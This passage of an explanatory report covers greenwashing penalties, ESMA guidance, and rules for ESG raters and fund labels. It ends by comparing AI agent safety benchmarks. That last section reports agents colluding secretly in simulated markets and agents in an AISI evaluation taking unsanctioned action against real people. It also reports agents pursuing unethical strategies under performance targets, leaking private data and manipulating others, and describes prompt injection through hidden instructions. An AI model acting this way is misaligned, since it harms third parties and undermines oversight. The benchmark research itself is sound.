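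In August 2026 the court ordered Fiducian to pay A$7.3 million, an amount the company and ASIC had jointly proposed. A$2.3 million was for the misleading statements and A$5 million for failing to run the fund with proper care. The penalty was nearly half of the A$15.6 million the fund held when it closed. Investors had earned about 7.6% a year, and there was no evidence of direct financial loss. ASIC's *Court orders Fiducian Investment Management Services to pay $7.3 million penalty* (2026) calls this the first greenwashing penalty for a breach of a fund operator's duty of care.

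Judging whether a mining company is "positive for society" normally requires defining that phrase. The court avoided most of that problem by asking what grounds Fiducian had for its statements about what the fund would hold and how Fiducian would monitor it. Fiducian admitted that it had no reasonable grounds for these statements about the future. On this reasoning, they would have been liable to mislead even if every company in the fund had been admirable, because Fiducian had not checked.

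### What the authorities judged

In most of these cases, the authority compared the firm's practice with a standard the firm had set itself in a policy, prospectus or advertisement. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Levies $19‑Million Fine on Deutsche Bank Subsidiary* explains that US advisers did not need an ESG policy, but those that had one had to follow it and be able to prove that they did. The authorities would have had no greenwashing case against a fund that held the same assets but made no ethical claims.

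The New South Wales court said that once Fiducian had seen that the holdings did not match the objectives, it should have changed the objectives, the disclosure statement or the investments. Changing either of the first two would not have required selling any BHP shares.

DWS and Fiducian don't completely fit the description. They were at fault partly because they could not show whether their statements were true, which is different from a proven gap between what they said and what they did. A firm that makes a claim it cannot check can break the rules even if the claim is correct.

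The Fiducian case also involved some judgement about the investments. Fiducian admitted that it should have recognised that the holdings did not align with the fund's ethical objectives. Some of those objectives were so vague that assessing alignment depends on a view about which companies do good. The court did not have to defend such a view because Fiducian did not contest the point. In a contested case, a manager might argue that a miner whose copper goes into power lines is positive for society, and a judge would have to answer that argument.

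The Danish financial regulator came closer to assessing the investments. In March 2025, according to Mondaq's briefing, it criticised three funds in the European Union's most demanding legal category for sustainable funds. It found that their processes did not ensure that investments contributed to environmental or social objectives or avoided significant harm. These tests came from European law rather than from the funds, although the funds had chosen to claim the category. The regulator still criticised how the funds tested their investments.

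Most of the penalties followed settlements or admissions. In the American cases, the SEC published its findings and the firms neither admitted nor denied them. Courts have therefore rarely heard a firm argue that its ethical claim was true, and nobody knows how well this approach would work against a firm that did.

### ESMA's principles for sustainability claims

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the European Union's financial regulators, says sustainability claims should be accurate, accessible, substantiated and up to date. ESMA did not write these principles for the cases above, but the cases show what each one would require.

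- **Accurate:** the claim fits what the firm actually does. Invesco's percentages did not, because they counted funds that ignored ESG information.
- **Accessible:** investors can find and understand the information. A Vanguard investor would have needed a plain statement of how much of the fund went through the screen.
- **Substantiated:** the firm has evidence for the claim. Fiducian had not compared its holdings with its promises.
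- **Up to date:** the firm corrects a claim when the facts change or when it learns that the claim is wrong. DWS left its policy online after its own checks had found the gaps.

*ESMA Principles And Good Practices To Avoid Greenwashing In Marketing Communications* (Viemont, 2026) describes ESMA's January 2026 guidance on ESG integration and exclusions, part of a series of notes that apply the principles to particular kinds of claims. A firm that advertises ESG integration should define it, explain how it affects the portfolio, and state whether it considers only risks to the investment or also the company's impact on others. ESMA considers it poor practice to use "ESG integration" as a catch-all label. For exclusions, firms should state their criteria and thresholds in plain language. Mercer's promise mentioned no threshold. If a fund promises to exclude companies that earn more than 10%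 of their revenue from gambling, investors know exactly what to expect.

On 12 October 2026 ESMA published two more notes. One covers impact claims, which are claims that an investment produces a positive environmental or social effect. According to National Law Review's summary, a firm should explain three things.

First, the firm should state its intention by naming the problem it wants to address and providing a "theory of change", an account of how its investments are supposed to help. General references to the United Nations' development goals are poor practice.

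The second is additionality, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the investor. ESMA asks firms to separate the company's impact from the investor's. Suppose a fund buys existing shares in a wind turbine maker from another shareholder. The company receives no money from the sale and would probably have built the same turbines anyway. The turbines may do a lot of good, but the fund can't claim credit for that just by owning the shares. It might have a better claim if it bought new shares that paid for a factory no one else would finance. ESMA recognises that additionality is hard to demonstrate, so it emphasises a clear rationale. It also criticises funds that take full credit for a company's progress when other investors contributed.

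The third is measurement. Firms should choose relevant indicators, explain whether each one measures outputs, outcomes or impact, and report bad results as well as good ones. For a fund that finances clean water, the number of wells is an output and the number of households that use them is an outcome. The impact is how much less illness there is than there would have been without the wells.

The other note covers claims about the transition to a low-carbon economy. In ESMA's example, a fund aims to cut the carbon intensity of its portfolio by 30% between 2024 and the end of 2029. Good practice includes stating which emissions the target covers, setting interim milestones, and making clear that the target is not a claim about emissions in the real economy. The last point matters because a fund can reach the target by selling its shares in a cement company, even if the company's emissions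 don't change.

A fund needs much more evidence to follow these notes than it would have needed to support the process claims in the enforcement cases. The notes still give no guidance on which problems are worth solving or how to compare clean water with lower emissions. They apply to marketing and voluntary reports, not to legal documents such as a prospectus. They create no new legal requirements, but national regulators may use them when assessing whether a claim is misleading.

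### Whether enforcement makes firms go quiet

Managers who fear a penalty can protect themselves by making fewer claims, and some critics worry that honest firms will stop describing good work. Understating one's sustainability efforts is called "greenhushing".

Aligiannis, whose law firm advises Australian financial companies, expects less enforcement from ASIC because companies are probably removing ESG claims to avoid having to substantiate them. His first piece of advice to clients is to "say less, but say it accurately". These are his impressions, and he gives no count of claims withdrawn. A count would also be hard to interpret, because enforcement is meant to make managers remove claims they can't support, but investors lose out when managers remove true ones.

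The penalties might well deter managers from offering small ethical funds. Vanguard earned about A$1 million in fees from its fund between 2018 and 2020, and its penalty was more than twelve times that amount. Fiducian's penalty was more than eleven times what it had earned from its fund in nine years. Both funds ran at a loss. However, most of ASIC's interventions were far milder. Between July 2022 and June 2024 it obtained 60 corrections to disclosures and issued 19 infringement notices, which cost firms A$270,360 in total.

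Vanguard's experience also suggests that a firm can correct a claim without losing its customers. After it published the corrected disclosure in February 2021, withdrawals did not rise materially, and its annual revenue from the fund grew from about A$0.98 million in 2021 to A$1.35 million in 2022. This is weak evidence because it covers only one fund and the revenue came partly from money invested before the correction.

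Firms in the United States also have a political reason to avoid ESG claims. Mondaq's briefing on 2026 describes ESG as a politically charged term there and says managers increasingly prefer "sustainability". Some states treat ESG factors as irrelevant to financial returns and restrict their use by public pension funds, often with exceptions. If American managers now make fewer ESG claims, it would be hard to tell how much of the decline is due to the SEC's penalties and how much to political pressure.

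The SEC penalised Invesco in November 2024. It brought that case and its earlier one against DWS under general anti-fraud rules for investment advisers, which cover misleading statements of any kind, including a manager's false claim to ignore ESG factors. Sanjay Wadhwa, then deputy director of the SEC's enforcement division, said of the DWS case that advisers "must ensure that their actions conform to their words".

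Some European funds may say less about ESG because of the law itself. Under the proposed revision of the European Union's rules, funds outside the new sustainability categories would face strict limits on how much they may say about ESG in their documents. According to Mondaq's briefing, investors who care about ESG are likely to put more of their demands into side letters, which are private agreements between a fund and a single investor. These commitments could be quite precise, and the investor could sue over them, but other investors and the public would not see them.

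## What regulators require of raters and labels

The penalties for greenwashing came after a fund manager had made a misleading claim, but the European Union and the United Kingdom have also written rules that apply beforehand. The rules for ESG raters govern how a rater works and leave the scores to the rater. The rules for funds and consumer products define what a name or label may mean, so a fund has to meet set conditions before it calls itself "sustainable".

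### The European rules for raters

The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings puts raters under the direct supervision of ESMA, which can demand information, inspect offices and impose fines. Raters that wanted to keep operating had to notify ESMA by 2 August 2026, and medium-sized and large ones then had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers*. Applicants may operate until ESMA approves or refuses their application. Since 2 November, other firms may distribute only ratings from raters that have applied or appear in ESMA's public register, according to Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner Finance November 2026* (2026). A rating on sale in December 2026 may therefore come from a rater whose methods ESMA has not yet reviewed.

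Raters have to publish their methods, models and main assumptions, and give their customers more detail. They also have to disclose the limits of their data and methods, and state whether a rating covers the risk to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both. The regulation's preamble states a preference for separate environmental, social and governance ratings over a single one. A rater that combines them has to disclose the weight of each.

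A rater must notify a company before rating it for the first time. The company can ask for the data behind its rating and point out errors, but it may not influence the method or the result. These corrections should remove some disagreements over recorded facts, which are the simplest kind.

The rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern what else a rater sells. A rater may not sell consulting, credit ratings or audits from the same legal entity as its ESG ratings. It may run some other businesses from that entity if it has adequate safeguards. If the other business provides benchmarks, such as stock indexes, ESMA decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The ban on consulting matters because a company could pay consultants to improve a score that their colleagues award. But the separate entities can still belong to one group, whose owners would profit from both businesses.

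The law does not cover ratings that one customer orders for private use, ratings that an investment firm produces only for its own use, or free ratings from non-profit organisations. Nearly all the large investors in Pfaff and Utermarck's survey build their own scores, so a good deal of rating happens outside ESMA's supervision. A fund manager that advertises its own ratings must still publish information on how it produces them.

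Linklaters lists five supplementary regulations, on disclosure, separation of businesses, fees, fines and applications. The European Union published them between 28 July and 1 September 2026 and applied them retroactively from 2 July. The disclosure and separation rules appeared five days before raters had to notify ESMA.

None of these rules defines what a rater should count as good conduct. Raters must use methods that are rigorous, systematic and capable of justification, and must review them at least once a year. The preamble encourages raters to consider both risk and impact, but says the law should not interfere with methods or the content of ratings, because a variety of methods serves different customers and promotes competition. The European Commission's original proposal also left raters in full control of their methods.

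### The British rules for raters

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published its final rules for ESG raters on 3 November 2026. According to the FCA's *PS26/22*, raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028.

*Understanding the UK ESG ratings market* reports an FCA survey of 111 users and 26 raters. Among users, 55% complained of weak systems and controls, such as outdated data, and 48% of unclear or overly complex information, while 40% worried about governance and 26% about conflicts of interest. With about a hundred answers, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points, but the complaints are clearly common.

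The rules cover transparency, governance, conflicts of interest, and dealings with rated companies. The FCA's *ESG (Environmental, Social, Governance) ratings* (2025), the consultation paper that preceded them, proposed that raters publish each product's objective, what a high or low rating means, and whether they compare a company with its industry or with a fixed standard. Raters would also have to explain publicly how they fill gaps in the data, when they last made a material change to their method, and how they use AI. Customers and rated companies would get more detail, including the factors, weights and data behind an individual rating and the reason for any material change to that rating.

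Refinitiv's customers could have used that last item in 2021, when most of its historical scores changed without an announcement.

The FCA's final rules are somewhat lighter than the draft. According to Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026), raters may make some disclosures once for a whole product instead of repeating them for every rating, and the rules protect trade secrets. Raters must give a company at least two business days' notice before publishing its first rating.

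According to the FCA's announcement, the British regime "does not prescribe a particular sustainability view or methodology", so two authorised raters can obey every rule and still put the same company at opposite ends of their scales. Authorisation shows that a rater has certain procedures, but is not evidence that the ratings are right. The FCA's general rules also ban firms from claiming or implying that the FCA has endorsed their business.

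The choice also limits what the FCA can enforce. It can act against a rater that departs from its published method, hides a conflict of interest or is careless with data. These failings resemble those of the fund managers who broke their own policies. It cannot act against a rater merely because its method ignores taxes or gives a polluted river very little weight, if the rater discloses this.

The FCA leaves it to users to judge whether a rating suits their purpose, which is reasonable for a large pension fund that employs analysts. Someone saving for retirement usually sees a rating only in a fund's marketing and may never read the method. The draft rules would allow, but not require, the fund to pass the rater's explanations on to such a saver.

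### Objections to the rules for raters

Critics doubt that publishing methods will make ratings comparable. The FCA's draft asked raters to disclose their "main assumptions (eg, on financial materiality)". Cindrak, whose firm Minerva would have to comply, objects that the FCA did not define materiality. One rater might treat an issue as material if it affects profits within a few years, and another if it appears on SASB's list for the industry. Even if both disclosed their assumptions faithfully, a customer would still have to work out why they treat different issues as material.

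The FCA's draft would partly address this by requiring a rater to state whether its product assesses risks, impacts or something else. That would separate the most different products, but it would not distinguish between two raters who both claim to measure financial risk and disagree about which risks matter.

Cindrak raises the same objection to "material" changes of method. A data correction that one rater considers routine might lead another to notify every customer. She proposes excluding routine updates, corrections and changes that do not affect the overall rating. The last exception would prevent many pointless notices, but a rater that grades from AAA to CCC could change its underlying scores considerably without changing any letter grade.

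The FCA lists comparability among its aims, but its consultation paper also sets a more modest one, that users should understand why ratings differ. Disclosure suits this second aim. If two raters publish their categories and weights, a customer can see that one counts taxes and the other does not. But Berg and colleagues found that most of the disagreement would remain even if raters used the same scope and weights, because they score the same category differently. Publishing their methods can explain those differences but not remove them.

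ESG Book, a data provider, supported disclosure as a remedy for "black-box" methods but called the European rules more comprehensive than the British draft. Unlike European law, the draft did not require raters to publish the weights of the E, S and G parts of a combined rating. Cindrak asked the FCA to add this requirement. She also noted that the European rules require raters to separate rating staff physically from consulting staff, whereas the British draft relied on procedures. A rater that works in both markets may have to run two compliance programmes.

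Small raters are likely to feel these costs most, because a rater with ten employees has to write much the same policies as one with a thousand. The European Union lets small raters follow lighter rules for three years if they stay within at least two of three limits: €5 million in assets, €10 million in annual turnover and 50 employees. Cindrak complained that the British draft had no equivalent. The final British rules set a revenue threshold of £500,000 a year, but it only affects when a rater should apply, not what it must do afterwards.

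The FCA responds that its rules are proportionate to a firm's size and activities. It did not set special capital requirements for raters, partly because most users buy from more than one, so they would suffer less if one failed. It also exempted raters from its Consumer Duty, a set of obligations to retail customers. Both decisions save money for large raters as well as small ones. If compliance costs drive small raters out, the remaining raters may agree more closely simply because fewer methods are left. The European regulation suggests that anyone who commissions ratings from two raters consider choosing one with a market share of 10% or less.

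Raters and rated companies also disagree about notifying companies in advance. Cindrak warns that companies may use advance notice to pressure a rater, and that a rater covering thousands of companies would struggle to find the right contact at each. The Investor Relations Society, which represents staff who deal with companies' shareholders, asked for clearer minimum response times and more help for smaller companies. In its 2023 survey, 73% of such staff found ESG data hard to collect. The FCA's choice of two business days leans towards the raters, because that is enough time to spot a wrong figure but probably not enough for a small company to assemble new evidence.

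### How a disclosure rule became a label

The second route, defining what labels mean, began in Europe with the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), which was not meant to create labels. It has applied to fund managers since March 2021. Article 8 lists what a manager must disclose about a fund that "promotes" environmental or social characteristics, and Article 9 does the same for a fund whose objective is sustainable investment.

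Articles 8 and 9 of the SFDR tell managers what to disclose, and no authority awards them to funds as quality marks. But managers soon advertised "Article 8 funds" and "Article 9 funds", which the financial press called light green and dark green. Investors choosing among thousands of funds could go by the article number instead of reading the often long documents. Proskauer's *Council position on SFDR reform agreed* describes the result as a "quasi-labelling regime" with disclosures that investors find hard to compare.

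The articles worked poorly as labels. Article 8 sets no minimum share of a fund's money that must serve the characteristics it promotes, so it can cover both a strict ethical fund and one that only excludes a few weapons makers. The law defines a sustainable investment as one that contributes to an environmental or social objective, does no significant harm to other such objectives, and is in a company with good governance, but each manager decides how to test for a contribution. Two managers could therefore hold the same shares and report very different percentages of sustainable investment, just as two raters can give one company different scores.

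European authorities made clear in 2021 that an Article 9 fund should hold almost only sustainable investments, and more detailed disclosure rules were due to take effect in January 2023. In the last quarter of 2022, managers moved about 300 funds with roughly €175 billion in assets from Article 9 to Article 8, according to the fund research company Morningstar. They could do this without selling any shares. Investors who had treated Article 9 as a quality mark learned that the classification had depended on the manager's own reading of the law.

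### The categories that will replace Articles 8 and 9

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to replace the two articles with real categories. The Council, which represents national governments, settled its position in June 2026, and the European Parliament announced its position on 5 October, according to Mondaq's *SFDR 2.0 In Focus*. The Commission announced that the Council and Parliament had reached a political agreement on 19 November.

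William Fry's *SFDR 2.0* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three categories:

- **Sustainable** is for funds that contribute to sustainability goals.
- **Transition** is for funds that invest in companies or projects on a credible path away from unsustainable activities.
- **ESG Basics** is for funds that integrate ESG considerations but do not meet the stricter conditions of the other two.

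A fund in any category must invest at least 70% of its portfolio in line with its sustainability strategy and exclude certain harmful industries. Funds outside the categories may not use sustainability terms in their names or marketing.

The agreement is not yet law. Loyens & Loeff's *SFDR 2.0* (2026) reported on 4 December that the final text was still awaited. Lawmakers aimed to adopt it by the end of 2026, and the rules would apply two years after publication, so Articles 8 and 9 will probably stay in use until late 2028 or later.

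Lawmakers who define a label must make judgements that they avoid in the rules for raters. The clearest example is whether a Transition fund may count shares in oil and gas companies towards its 70%. The Commission's proposal did not provide for this, but the agreement allows it if the company has a time-bound plan to cut its emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, spends at least 20% of its capital budget on activities on the European Union's official list of sustainable activities, and raises that share over time. No measurement can show that 20% is correct, but the figure is public, so critics can challenge it and could reasonably ask for 50%, or for no oil companies at all.

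In the Sustainable category, a fund automatically passes the 70% test if it puts at least 20% of its money into activities on the official list. The Commission had proposed a 15% threshold for this automatic pass.

A 70% threshold lets a fund put up to 30% of its money in other investments, subject to the exclusions. In its *SFDR review* (2026), Eurosif responded to the Council's position by asking for clear disclosure of the portion of some holdings that serves only to diversify a fund. It welcomed mandatory disclaimers on funds outside the categories, which help investors distinguish these funds from those in the categories. Under the agreement, managers of funds sold only to professional investors can opt out of the categories.

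Under the Commission's proposal, a fund could qualify for the ESG Basics label with an above-average ESG rating, so whether it qualifies could depend on which rater scores it. If raters agree on funds only as much as the six raters agreed on companies in 2014, a fund that one rater puts below average would have about a one in three chance of being above average with another. If the final text keeps this test and lets managers choose their rater, a manager whose fund fails with one rater can try another.

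### Fund names and fund labels already in force

ESMA's guidelines on fund names have applied to new funds since November 2024 and to existing funds since May 2025. A fund with an ESG or sustainability term in its name should use at least 80% of its investments to meet its environmental or social characteristics or its sustainable investment objective. Funds that use most environmental terms, such as "green" or "climate", also have to exclude certain companies. A fund with "green" in its name may not invest in a company that earns 1% or more of its revenue from coal, or 10% or more from oil. Funds with "social", "governance" or "transition" in their names follow a shorter list, which excludes companies involved in controversial weapons or tobacco and companies that violate international norms such as the UN Global Compact.

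Fixed thresholds make a fund's promise easier to check, but the 80% is the share of investments that must meet characteristics the fund itself chooses. If a manager promotes a weak one, such as holding companies that have a water policy, the threshold only guarantees that most of the portfolio meets a weak test.

Since July 2024, British fund managers have been able to use four official labels. The FCA wrote the conditions, and managers decide whether their funds meet them and notify the FCA before using a label.

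- **Sustainability Focus** funds invest mainly in assets that meet a credible standard of sustainability.
- **Sustainability Improvers** funds invest in assets that could become more sustainable over time.
- **Sustainability Impact** funds aim for a measurable positive effect on an environmental or social problem.
- **Sustainability Mixed Goals** funds combine two or more of these approaches.

A labelled fund needs a specific sustainability objective, at least 70% of its assets invested in line with it, and indicators to measure progress. A fund sold to ordinary investors without a label may not use "sustainable" or "impact" in its name, and if it uses other sustainability terms, it must explain why it has no label. Before these rules, anyone would have had to read the small print to tell an impact fund from one that simply bought well-managed companies.

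The FCA's labels leave more to the manager than the European categories do. The manager chooses the standard of sustainability and has to show that it is robust and evidence-based. Someone independent of the investment team has to assess it. The FCA avoids writing a list of approved activities this way, but a saver who buys two funds with the Focus label may get two different standards of sustainability.

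| Rule | Minimum share of investments | Who sets the test for that share | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA fund names | 80% | Mostly the manager, plus fixed exclusions | In force |
| UK fund labels | 70% | The manager, within FCA criteria | In force |
| New European categories | 70% | The law, through lists of permitted investments | Agreed, not yet adopted |

### Labels on consumer products

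Directive (EU) 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, began to apply on 27 September 2026. It covers voluntary labels that promote a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. Traders may show consumers such a label only if a public authority created it or it is based on a certification scheme.

Under the directive, the scheme's requirements must be public, and its owner must develop them in consultation with experts and affected groups. The scheme must be open to every trader that can meet the requirements. A body independent of both the owner and the trader must check compliance, and the scheme must provide for suspending or withdrawing the label when a trader breaks the rules.

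If the garden furniture maker designed its own "fair purchasing" badge and printed it on chairs for European consumers, it would now break the rules even if it treated every sawmill well. With a certified badge, consumers would know that someone else had checked the firm against published requirements, but those requirements could be undemanding. Another scheme could also legally certify "fair purchasing" for prompt payment alone.

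The directive bans general claims such as "environmentally friendly" or "green" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims, based on carbon offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate. These narrow bans cover only environmental claims. For social claims, whose definitions are harder to agree on, the directive relies mostly on certification and on the general law against misleading consumers.

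### Whether the rules have changed anything

ESMA's fund-name guidelines offer the best evidence so far. In December 2025 ESMA researchers reported on nearly 1,000 notices that the European Union's largest fund managers had sent to investors. About two-thirds of the funds had changed their names, mostly to drop or replace ESG terms, and more than half changed their investment policies, usually to strengthen their sustainability commitments. Funds with more fossil fuel investments were more likely to change their names.

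The rules therefore changed what managers called their funds and, to some extent, what the funds are allowed to buy. A fund that drops "ESG" from its name but keeps its oil shares has a more accurate name, but its holdings are no greener. The notices cover only large managers, and a stricter written policy does not necessarily change what a fund buys, particularly if it was already avoiding the excluded companies.

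There is no comparable evidence yet on raters. The European regime has applied only since July 2026 and the British one has not started. Christensen and colleagues found that compulsory reporting increased disagreement, but they studied disclosure by companies, whereas the new laws require it from raters.

The law's effect will be difficult to measure. The usual method would compare ratings the law covers with ratings it does not, but the same few raters score companies worldwide, so a rater that improves its method for Europe will probably use it elsewhere too. A researcher could instead compare how much the raters disagreed before and after July 2026, using copies of the scores saved at the time.

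## How tests of AI agents' public-interest conduct can disagree

Scoring an AI agent's conduct requires the same kinds of choices as rating a company on ESG, but apparently nobody has published a comparison of how far raters disagree in the two fields. The closest work is *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), which presents a framework for responsible-AI assessment based on the overlap between ESG risks and AI risks but does not study how assessors disagree.

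Nobody seems to have collected several raters' scores and indicators for the same AI agents, as Berg and colleagues did for companies. Splitting disagreement about AI agents into scope, measurement and weight is therefore an inference from the ESG research. Most of the evidence on AI tests comes from studies of whether safety tests measure what their designers intended.

### What scope, measurement and weight mean for an agent

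For an AI agent, scope is the set of people and harms that a rating counts. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) point out that "responsible" raises the question "responsible to whom?" Their answers include society as a whole, a marketplace of principals, suppliers and third parties, and the individual user. One rater of the furniture maker's purchasing agent might count only the suppliers the agent negotiates with, while another might also count the rival furniture makers who can't get timber, the people downstream of the plating works, or the electricity the agent uses.

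The same conduct can earn a good or bad mark depending on whose interests a test counts. Suppose two furniture makers' agents settle on the same low price for timber and stop competing for it. A rater who counts only the two firms would call this cooperation, but the sawmills would call it a cartel. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes ColludeBench, a test in which agents secretly collude in simulated markets, auctions and other workflows. Collusion cut consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, from 79.3 to zero.

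A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks for agent safety, published from 2023 to early 2026, and sorted them into ten categories of risk. These include misuse, privacy and risks from groups of agents, but none specifically covers how an agent treats the other side in ordinary bargaining.

A tester's scope may even leave out people whom the test itself affects. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a routine evaluation of hacking skills on 28 July 2026. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A score for hacking skill alone would not account for the effects on those people.

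Measurement covers everything that goes into a category score, including the scenario, the wording of the agent's instructions, its tools, the other participants and the judge. ESG raters assessing a company all look at the same history, whereas someone who tests an AI agent creates the conduct to be scored. Two testers can accurately record what an agent did and still get different results because they put it in different situations.

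A test's instructions alone can make a large difference to its result. Kolt asks whether there are implicit limits on what an agent may do if a user tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. A tester has to decide whether to state those limits, because an agent might respect every limit it receives in writing but do badly when it has to infer them.

Weight is the importance a rater gives one interest relative to another. A tester who only counts incidents gives them all equal weight. Li and colleagues found that only two of the 40 benchmarks weight harms by severity, so most would count an unnecessary notification the same as $10,000 sent to the wrong account. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends multiplying the severity of each harm by its likelihood, and treats designing a safety test as a process that involves value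 judgements. Someone rating a purchasing agent, for example, would have to decide how many late payments to a sawmill are as bad as one polluted river.

### Two ratings of the purchasing agent

Suppose two raters score the purchasing agent in standard deviations from the average agent, so that zero is average. The numbers are made up.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
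|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Harm to third parties avoided | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Energy use | −1.0 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
| Access for small suppliers | not covered | none | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Composite score | 0.48 | | −0.14 | |

The raters could have reached these scores in reasonable ways. To test honesty, Rater A might check the agent's answers to direct questions from suppliers. Rater B might tell the agent to cut costs by a tenth and then search its negotiations for invented rival offers. To test for harm, Rater A might check whether the agent avoids a supplier with a pollution fine on file, while Rater B might simulate three months of purchasing and also count late payments and hoarded timber.

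The composite scores differ by 0.62. Splitting this gap the way ESG rating gaps are split requires common weights for the two shared categories. For a single agent, it is enough to use the midpoints of the tests' weights, which are 0.45 for honesty and 0.35 for harm avoided.

scope = (−1.0 × 0.2) − (0.5 × 0.2) = −0.30

measurement = (1.0 − 0.2) × 0.45 + (0.6 + 0.8) × 0.35 = 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85

weight = (1.0 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.05) − (−0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07

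The three parts add up to the gap of 0.62. The scope part is negative because the categories that only one rater covers lower Rater A's total and raise Rater B's, which hides part of their disagreement about honesty and harm. If the raters agreed to drop those categories and use the common weights, the gap would grow to 0.85, or to about 1.06 if they also rescaled the weights to add up to one.

If a badge went to agents with above-average scores, this agent would earn it under Rater A but not under Rater B. Both raters could be right, because the agent may well answer direct questions truthfully but bluff when its principal demands savings.

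### Tests of cooperation

Researchers began measuring how AI systems treat others before companies sold agents widely. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, put AI players into 134 text adventure games and counted how often they harmed other characters or sought power. GovSim, from 2024, simulated communities of agents that shared a resource such as a fishery, and most of the models exhausted it. Newer models have since replaced those tested in both projects, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

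Much of the recent work uses games from economics. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation rates in such games differ by a factor of 48 across 25 models. Four of Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated 1.5% to 6.3% of the time. People cooperate about 37% of the time in comparable experiments. The models played much alike in games of pure competition.

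Another of the games, the ultimatum game, is closer to the purchasing agent's work. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the sum, compared with a human average of 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. A sawmill selling to the agent would presumably prefer the more generous model, while the furniture maker using the agent might prefer the other.

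These results suggest that a model's developer strongly influences how cooperative it is. But *CoopEval* (2026) reports that all the modern models tested, large or small, reasoning or not, defected throughout in standard social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by defecting and the group loses. The two studies may differ in their models, prompts and exact game rules, any of which could explain part of the contrast.

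*CoopEval* also added mechanisms to the games that should, in theory, make cooperation worthwhile. Some worked far better than others in mixed groups of models. An agent's cooperativeness therefore depends partly on the rules it operates under. For example, a purchasing agent might treat suppliers better in a market where suppliers can tell each other how it treated them.

An agent's results also depend on who else is playing. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports on a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which members of a group contribute to a common target and risk losing what they kept if the group misses it. Researchers filled the seats with two models at a time, in varying proportions. On a scale up to 100, these were the results for groups that included Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

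| Other model in the group | Group result |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 |

The proportion of each model in a group also mattered. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B scored 23 with one Claude agent and 100 with five. The risk of loss made little difference to some pairs of models. Gemini and Qwen scored 8 at a 10% risk and 10 at a 90% risk.

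A rater who tested Gemini only alongside Grok would call it an excellent partner, while one who tested it only alongside Qwen would find that the group nearly always did badly. Company raters rarely face this problem to the same degree, because a company's labour record doesn't depend on which other companies the rater assesses.

### Tests of honesty and harm to others

ODCV-Bench comes closest to the situation of an agent under orders to save money. According to Li and colleagues, it has 40 scenarios from six professional fields, in which an agent's performance target conflicts with an ethical or legal constraint. In one version the instructions explicitly demand the outcome, while in the other the agent has only an incentive to achieve it. Some models behaved worse in the incentive version, where they worked out unethical strategies without prompting. A rater who used only the version with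 explicit instructions would rate those models too highly for a firm that just sets targets.

Tests of "honesty" measure different things. MASK tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when pressured to lie. RealityTest, which AISI announced in June 2026, tests whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked, in speech and text and in five languages. A purchasing agent could do well on both and still invent a cheaper offer when negotiating with the sawmill, unless one of the tests included that sort of negotiation.

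Agents can harm others even when nobody tries to trick or corrupt them. In MAGPIE, which Li and colleagues also describe, several agents must share some information to complete a task but keep the rest private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information despite explicit instructions not to, and used manipulation in 38.2% of cases. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1%. In a separate test of 16 models on social-platform fraud, simulated users fell for the fraud about twice as often when agents colluded.

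The realism of the setting seems to matter too. In ToolEmu, a language model imitates the tools an agent uses, and the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. In OpenAgentSafety, agents use a real browser, files and messaging inside an isolated computer system, and they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake, even with harmless requests. The tasks and models also differed, so the setting can't explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues think some agents look safe in simple settings because they aren't capable enough to do damage there. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 use simplified test environments and only one uses a live one.

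### Whether the tests rank models alike

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, to see whether the models would rank in a similar order on each. AgentHarm measures how often an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a line in a supplier's quotation telling the purchasing agent to accept the price. The rates of unsafe behaviour for five of the models were as follows.

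| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

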